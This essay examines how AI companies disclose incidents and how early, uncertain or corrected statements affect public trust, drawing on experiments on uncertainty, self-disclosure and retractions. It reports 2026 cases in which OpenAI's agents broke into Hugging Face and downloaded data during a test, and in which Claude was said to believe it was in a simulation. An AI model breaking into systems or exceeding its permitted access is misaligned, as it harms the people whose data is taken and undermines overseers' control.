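The most useful survey would question the same people after each major disclosure. It would ask which of several recent incidents they had heard of, and include an invented one to catch people who say yes to everything. It would then ask those who had heard of the latest real incident how serious they thought it was and whether they had done anything about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Weighted Toplines* (2026) already includes a question on how much people have heard about AI, and most respondents had answered an earlier round, so the centre could add named incidents fairly cheaply.

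If awareness fell from one disclosure to the next but people who had heard about the incidents remained just as concerned, journalists and companies would need to reach more people. If awareness did not fall but concern did, even for incidents of similar severity, that would be evidence of fatigue. Asking people whether they thought earlier warnings had been exaggerated, and whether they thought they could do anything, would help to distinguish the cry-wolf effect from helplessness.

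An experiment could test repetition more directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read zero, one or six earlier disclosures, then show everyone a notice about the same serious new incident. Half the notices would include specific advice. If people who had read six disclosures remembered less of the new notice and were less willing to act than the others, repetition would be the cause. If the advice removed most of that difference, companies could keep disclosing often as long as they told readers what to do.

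Companies hold the best evidence on what people do after a disclosure. Hugging Face could publish the share of active users who replaced their tokens within a week of its July notice, and compare it with the share after any later notice. OpenAI could report how many of the groups it alerted opened the message, and how many of those secured the affected systems. Neither company would need to identify anyone, and the figures would show whether people ignored the warning or never received it.

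## Whether early and candid disclosure costs trust

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust very little. Admitting a mistake reduces it somewhat more, especially when nobody outside the company could have proved the mistake. Another company might still conclude from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that it is safer to say little until the facts are in. OpenAI published its first statement one day after finding evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its list of affected systems then grew for weeks. Anthropic spent six days on its July post and withdrew much of the explanation in September.

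### The case for waiting

First accounts are often wrong, and people can keep believing them even after a correction because they tend to prefer the version they heard first. If Anthropic had waited until September, it could have given the better explanation of its models' behaviour the first time.

A company that an agent has broken into may also need time to fix the vulnerability and warn its own users, preferably before strangers start looking for it. Leaving out the company's name doesn't always protect it, since a date and a description of the damage may be enough to identify a small firm. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts in July for this reason.

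Technical details can also help attackers, which was a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to say little about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

*How to tell the crisis* describes a well-established tension between a company's lawyers and its crisis team. Crisis managers recommend quick and full disclosure, but organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal and social consequences of what a spokesperson says. An honest account needs sentences such as "we should have noticed this earlier", which a plaintiff's lawyer would quote.

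A series of corrections can look like concealment. OpenAI mentioned "a few accounts" in brackets in July, then disclosed the loss of a whole research cluster in August. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was still discovering these facts or releasing them slowly. A single complete report would not have raised that suspicion.

These are good reasons to hold back particular details, such as a victim's name, the method of attack or a confident explanation of the cause, but much weaker reasons to hide the event itself. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it, and the advice would have been less useful six weeks later. The argument for waiting also depends on the assumption that people punish a company for an incomplete or changing account, which researchers have tested.

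### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third saw a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

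| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28. The range had no significant effect on either.

Later experiments varied the wording and the subject. Changing the width of the range made little difference. Adding the word "estimated" did no harm, but only because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. In an experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

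When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, giving a number with a range lowered trust in the source by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.21. A range also slightly lowered trust in the number itself, by 0.15, which is a sensible reaction to learning that a number is imprecise. The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. When the article gave a range of 3.7% to 4.1% for the unemployment rate, the 1,531 participants saw the rate as less certain but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

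The main result also held in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% had no significant effect on trust in the people responsible for the figure. A verbal caveat lowered that trust by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK and figures for daily deaths, neither form of uncertainty reduced trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either experiment, so a company should not expect it to.

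Some studies found that disclosing uncertainty reduced trust. Kerr and colleagues describe another COVID-19 study, in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing deaths forecast as a range instead of a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports that a margin of error combined with plain language made information seem less trustworthy in a Norwegian trial, though the effect was much smaller and not significant in an American one.

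The effect of uncertainty on trust also seems to depend on the reason for it. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. Reporting that experts disagree about an AI incident may therefore reduce trust slightly.

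The broadest review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. Of the 28 studies it covers, 23 found no effect. But most of the 28 studies used fictitious settings without a real communicator.

The verbal caveats in these experiments may have reduced trust because they were vague, rather than because they used words instead of numbers. "Somewhat higher or lower" sets no limits, so it gives readers less information than a numerical range. This matters for AI incidents, where the biggest unknown is usually why the agents did something, and a cause can't be given as a numerical range. A company can still be specific in words by saying which records it has searched, which explanations it is considering and when it expects to know more.

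Kerr and colleagues cite the closest test of an early statement that admits uncertainty, an experiment on estimates of the UK's economic output. A warning that the estimate would probably change as new information came in had no effect on trust in the estimate's source. However, expecting a revision doesn't reflect badly on a statistician. A company that says it doesn't know why its agents attacked someone is also admitting that it has imperfect control of them, and readers could reasonably trust it less for that.

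### Speaking before someone else does

Research on stealing thunder, or revealing one's own bad news before someone else does, began with courtroom trials. In a 1993 study, Williams and colleagues gave mock jurors different versions of a trial. In one version the defence revealed incriminating evidence, in another the prosecution did, and a third contained no such evidence. Jurors found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict when the defence revealed the evidence than when the prosecution did.

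Companies can benefit in a similar way. *Softening the blow* (2013) compared negative news that a company disclosed itself with similar news from a third party. Self-disclosure considerably reduced the harm to companies without a good reputation, because it made them seem more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who disclosed the news. So an AI company that people already distrust may have the most to gain from disclosing an incident itself.

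The benefit of early disclosure can disappear if people think the company is trying to manipulate them. According to *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In interviews for another study, some consumers regarded corporate self-disclosure as one more selfish tactic. An experiment in the same study still favoured self-disclosure, but also showed that companies needed to follow it with action to gain credibility. OpenAI's July admission would probably have been more effective without the promotional passages that led critics to call it marketing.

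Most of this evidence comes from invented cases. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, studied six pairs of real crises from Western and non-Western cultures, each comparing an organisation that had disclosed its own bad news with one that had not. They concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere.

The experiments also leave out the possibility that tempts companies most, which is that nobody ever finds out. A company that cares only about its reputation would compare the trust it loses by speaking with the trust it can expect to lose by staying silent:

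expected loss from silence = chance that someone else reveals the incident × loss if they do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 6 points of trust by disclosing an incident and 10 if someone else revealed it. Disclosing is better for the company only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. If people would also punish it for hiding the incident, raising the loss from exposure to 20 points, the threshold falls to 30%.

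OpenAI could hardly have kept its part in the July intrusion secret for long. Anthropic had more to lose by disclosing, since the two organisations it had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence of candour, although OpenAI's admission had already made people more curious about such tests.

The calculation also leaves out the victims. People whose data an agent has downloaded need to know even if the chance of exposure is 1%, which is a reason to legally require companies to tell them.

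### How much responsibility to accept

A company that decides to speak also has to decide how much blame to accept. In his situational crisis communication theory, the communication researcher Coombs argues that people judge an organisation's responsibility for a crisis partly by whether the cause was internal or external, and partly by whether the organisation could have controlled it. The more responsible people think the organisation is, the more responsibility he thinks its response should accept. A denial rejects responsibility, an excuse plays it down and an apology accepts it.

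The theory implies fairly clearly that OpenAI should accept responsibility for the July intrusion, because the cause was internal and at least partly controllable. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test, and staff had seen warnings weeks earlier. The 2025 espionage campaign is a more mixed case. Outsiders deliberately misused Anthropic's product, but Anthropic had some control over how easily they could do so.

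AI agents make these judgements harder because people may treat the agent as a separate actor. Some firms have encouraged this by blaming an AI agent, its developer or even the customer for an error. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, including the companies' statements and the media coverage. They concluded that several standard responses can work for AI failures, while others tend to fail. They also identified an emerging strategy that exploits uncertainty about who is accountable for AI.

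This supports Khlaaf's complaint that talk of autonomous machines can be convenient for the companies that build them. The evidence is limited, though, because a company whose failure was minor may get mild coverage whatever it says. The review also predates today's agents.

Experiments can hold the failure constant while changing the response. Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, compared denial, excuse and apology in an AI crisis, and also studied messages that express care for the people affected. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, two of the three responses "work fairly well". At least one of them must be denial or excuse, so a company concerned only with its reputation might not need to apologize.

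Other work suggests that companies could benefit from blaming the AI. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) proposes that consumers react less negatively to a harmful error by an algorithm than to the same error by a person. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) similarly reports that people tend to blame the AI first. But it adds that they put more blame on companies that have overstated what their AI can do, and judge AI more harshly when it has human traits. An apology that describes the model as unusually capable and determined could therefore damage the company's reputation as well as mislead the public.

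Coombs's theory is about protecting an organisation's reputation, so it is an incomplete guide to disclosure. If the public wrongly believes that a company could not have prevented an incident, an excuse would match that belief and leave people misinformed. A company should settle what the evidence shows about its responsibility before considering which response the public will accept.

### What a company leaves out

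In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and regulators later found that the company's account of the crash was incomplete. Omitting a known fact is different from admitting uncertainty, which tells readers that part of the story is missing. Readers have no reason to look for a fact the company left out, even if every sentence it published is true.

Cruise's regulator could check the company's account against the full video from the vehicle. The equivalent for an AI agent is the log of its actions and written reasoning. Wijk and her colleagues saw much of this material at OpenAI, but the company chose the period they could examine. A regulator with legal powers would not have to accept such a limit.

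It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an omission was deliberate. OpenAI's July statement did not mention the early warnings, but the people who drafted it may not have known about them. A company can help by stating what period it has reviewed and which teams it has asked. If OpenAI had said that it had not yet checked for earlier warnings, its statement would have been less flattering, but the August revelation would have been much less surprising.

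### When the account changes

A company that has published a false statement has to decide whether to correct it. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) studied the same decision for news organisations. In the experiment, 2,862 Americans saw an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then saw a second feed, where some saw CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question it, some saw both and some saw neither. The table compares each group with the people who saw neither.

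| What people saw next | Gain in accuracy of belief (four-point scale) | Change in trust in CBC (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's question only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Retraction, then question | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Question, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction greatly reduced belief in the false claim. Among people who saw no correction, 63.3% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw only the outsider's question and 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction. Trust fell by only 0.12 standard deviations, while accuracy rose by 0.91.

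But CBC lost more trust when it retracted the story than when it said nothing after an outsider questioned it. Retracting before the outsider spoke did not protect CBC either, which seems to contradict the research on stealing thunder.

This is probably because the outsider's message was weak. The outsider asked why CBC had relied on an unreliable source, but most people who saw the message still believed the story. In the trial experiment, the prosecution revealed the same damaging evidence that the defence would have. Silence may therefore protect an organisation's reputation when outsiders can only raise doubts, but not when they can prove what happened.

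If so, AI companies often have an incentive to stay silent, because they hold most of the evidence. Hugging Face was an exception among victims because it had its own detailed record of the attack. Giving regulators and independent investigators access to companies' logs would weaken this incentive, because companies would expect someone else to find their errors.

How a company words its first statement also affects how much trust it will lose if it later changes that statement. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the government said the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, it said the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and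 admitted that there might be things it did not know yet. All the participants then read that, according to the best research, the figure was nearer to 40%.

People who heard the confident and cautious versions of the announcement trusted the government's representative equally at first. Trust fell in both groups after the bad news, but it was then 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had heard the confident version. This means the typical person who heard the cautious version trusted the representative more than about 63% of those who heard the confident one. The result is encouraging because the cautious version preserved more trust even though 40% was outside its range too. But that version also used softer words such as "hopefully", so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the range.

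*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, describes an experiment that is closer to what happened to Anthropic, because it involved a reversed conclusion instead of a revised number. The researchers told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle, and later told them that new data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Explaining the reason for the uncertainty did not appear to do harm.

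Disclosing uncertainty early may also help people keep acting on advice. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave some of their 2,165 British participants a range around a vaccine's estimated effectiveness or risk of side effects. They then told participants about new results at the bad end of that range. Afterwards, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate. The result for side effects was similar but not quite statistically significant. The researchers did not measure trust in the people giving the information.

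The same pattern appears when the advice comes from a machine. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people whose artificial teammate let them down lost less trust in it if its advice had included a measure of uncertainty.

There is less evidence on how to word the correction itself. In six experiments about people such as doctors and politicians who confessed to wrongdoing, the confessors earned more trust when they explained why they were confessing or how they had realised what they had done wrong. The explanation increased trust even if they had taken no steps to put things right, though it did not make them seem more expert. The experiments suggest that a company should explain how it discovered an error as well as stating the correct facts. They don't show whether dating each change helps, but it is still worth doing because readers need the dates to work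 out what the company knew when.

### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI mostly added facts to its account, while Anthropic withdrew an explanation. The research suggests both companies could have prepared readers better in July. For example, Anthropic would have had less to withdraw in September if it had said it was still testing its assessment that Claude believed it was in a simulation.

Anthropic handled the correction fairly well in its September assessment, because it explained how it had gone wrong and what had changed its view. Explanations of this kind earned more trust in the experiments on confessions. OpenAI was also candid in conceding that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but it did not explain why it had left those signals out of its July statement.

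Nobody has measured how these revisions affected trust in either company. The polls from before and after July asked people about AI in general. To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to ask the same people in June, early August and late September how much they trusted OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether they had heard that the accounts had changed.

The experiments mostly concern statisticians, health authorities and journalists, whose job is to inform people, so they can't fill this gap. An AI company reports harm done by its own product, and readers may be quicker to see a correction as an admission of guilt. Most of the experiments also measured trust within minutes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* argues that researchers should also study long-term reactions, which matter more to a company that will probably have further incidents to disclose.

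None of the experiments compares an early account that may need correcting with a later, more complete one, which is the choice companies face. Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same facts about an incident in a different order. The first group would read a confident explanation, then its withdrawal six weeks later. The second would read an early statement that described the damage, gave advice and said the cause was still unknown, followed later by the explanation. The third would hear nothing for six weeks, then read everything at once, including the date the company first knew about the incident. Half of each group would imagine that the agent had downloaded their own data, since people who could have protected themselves sooner are likely to judge a delay more harshly.
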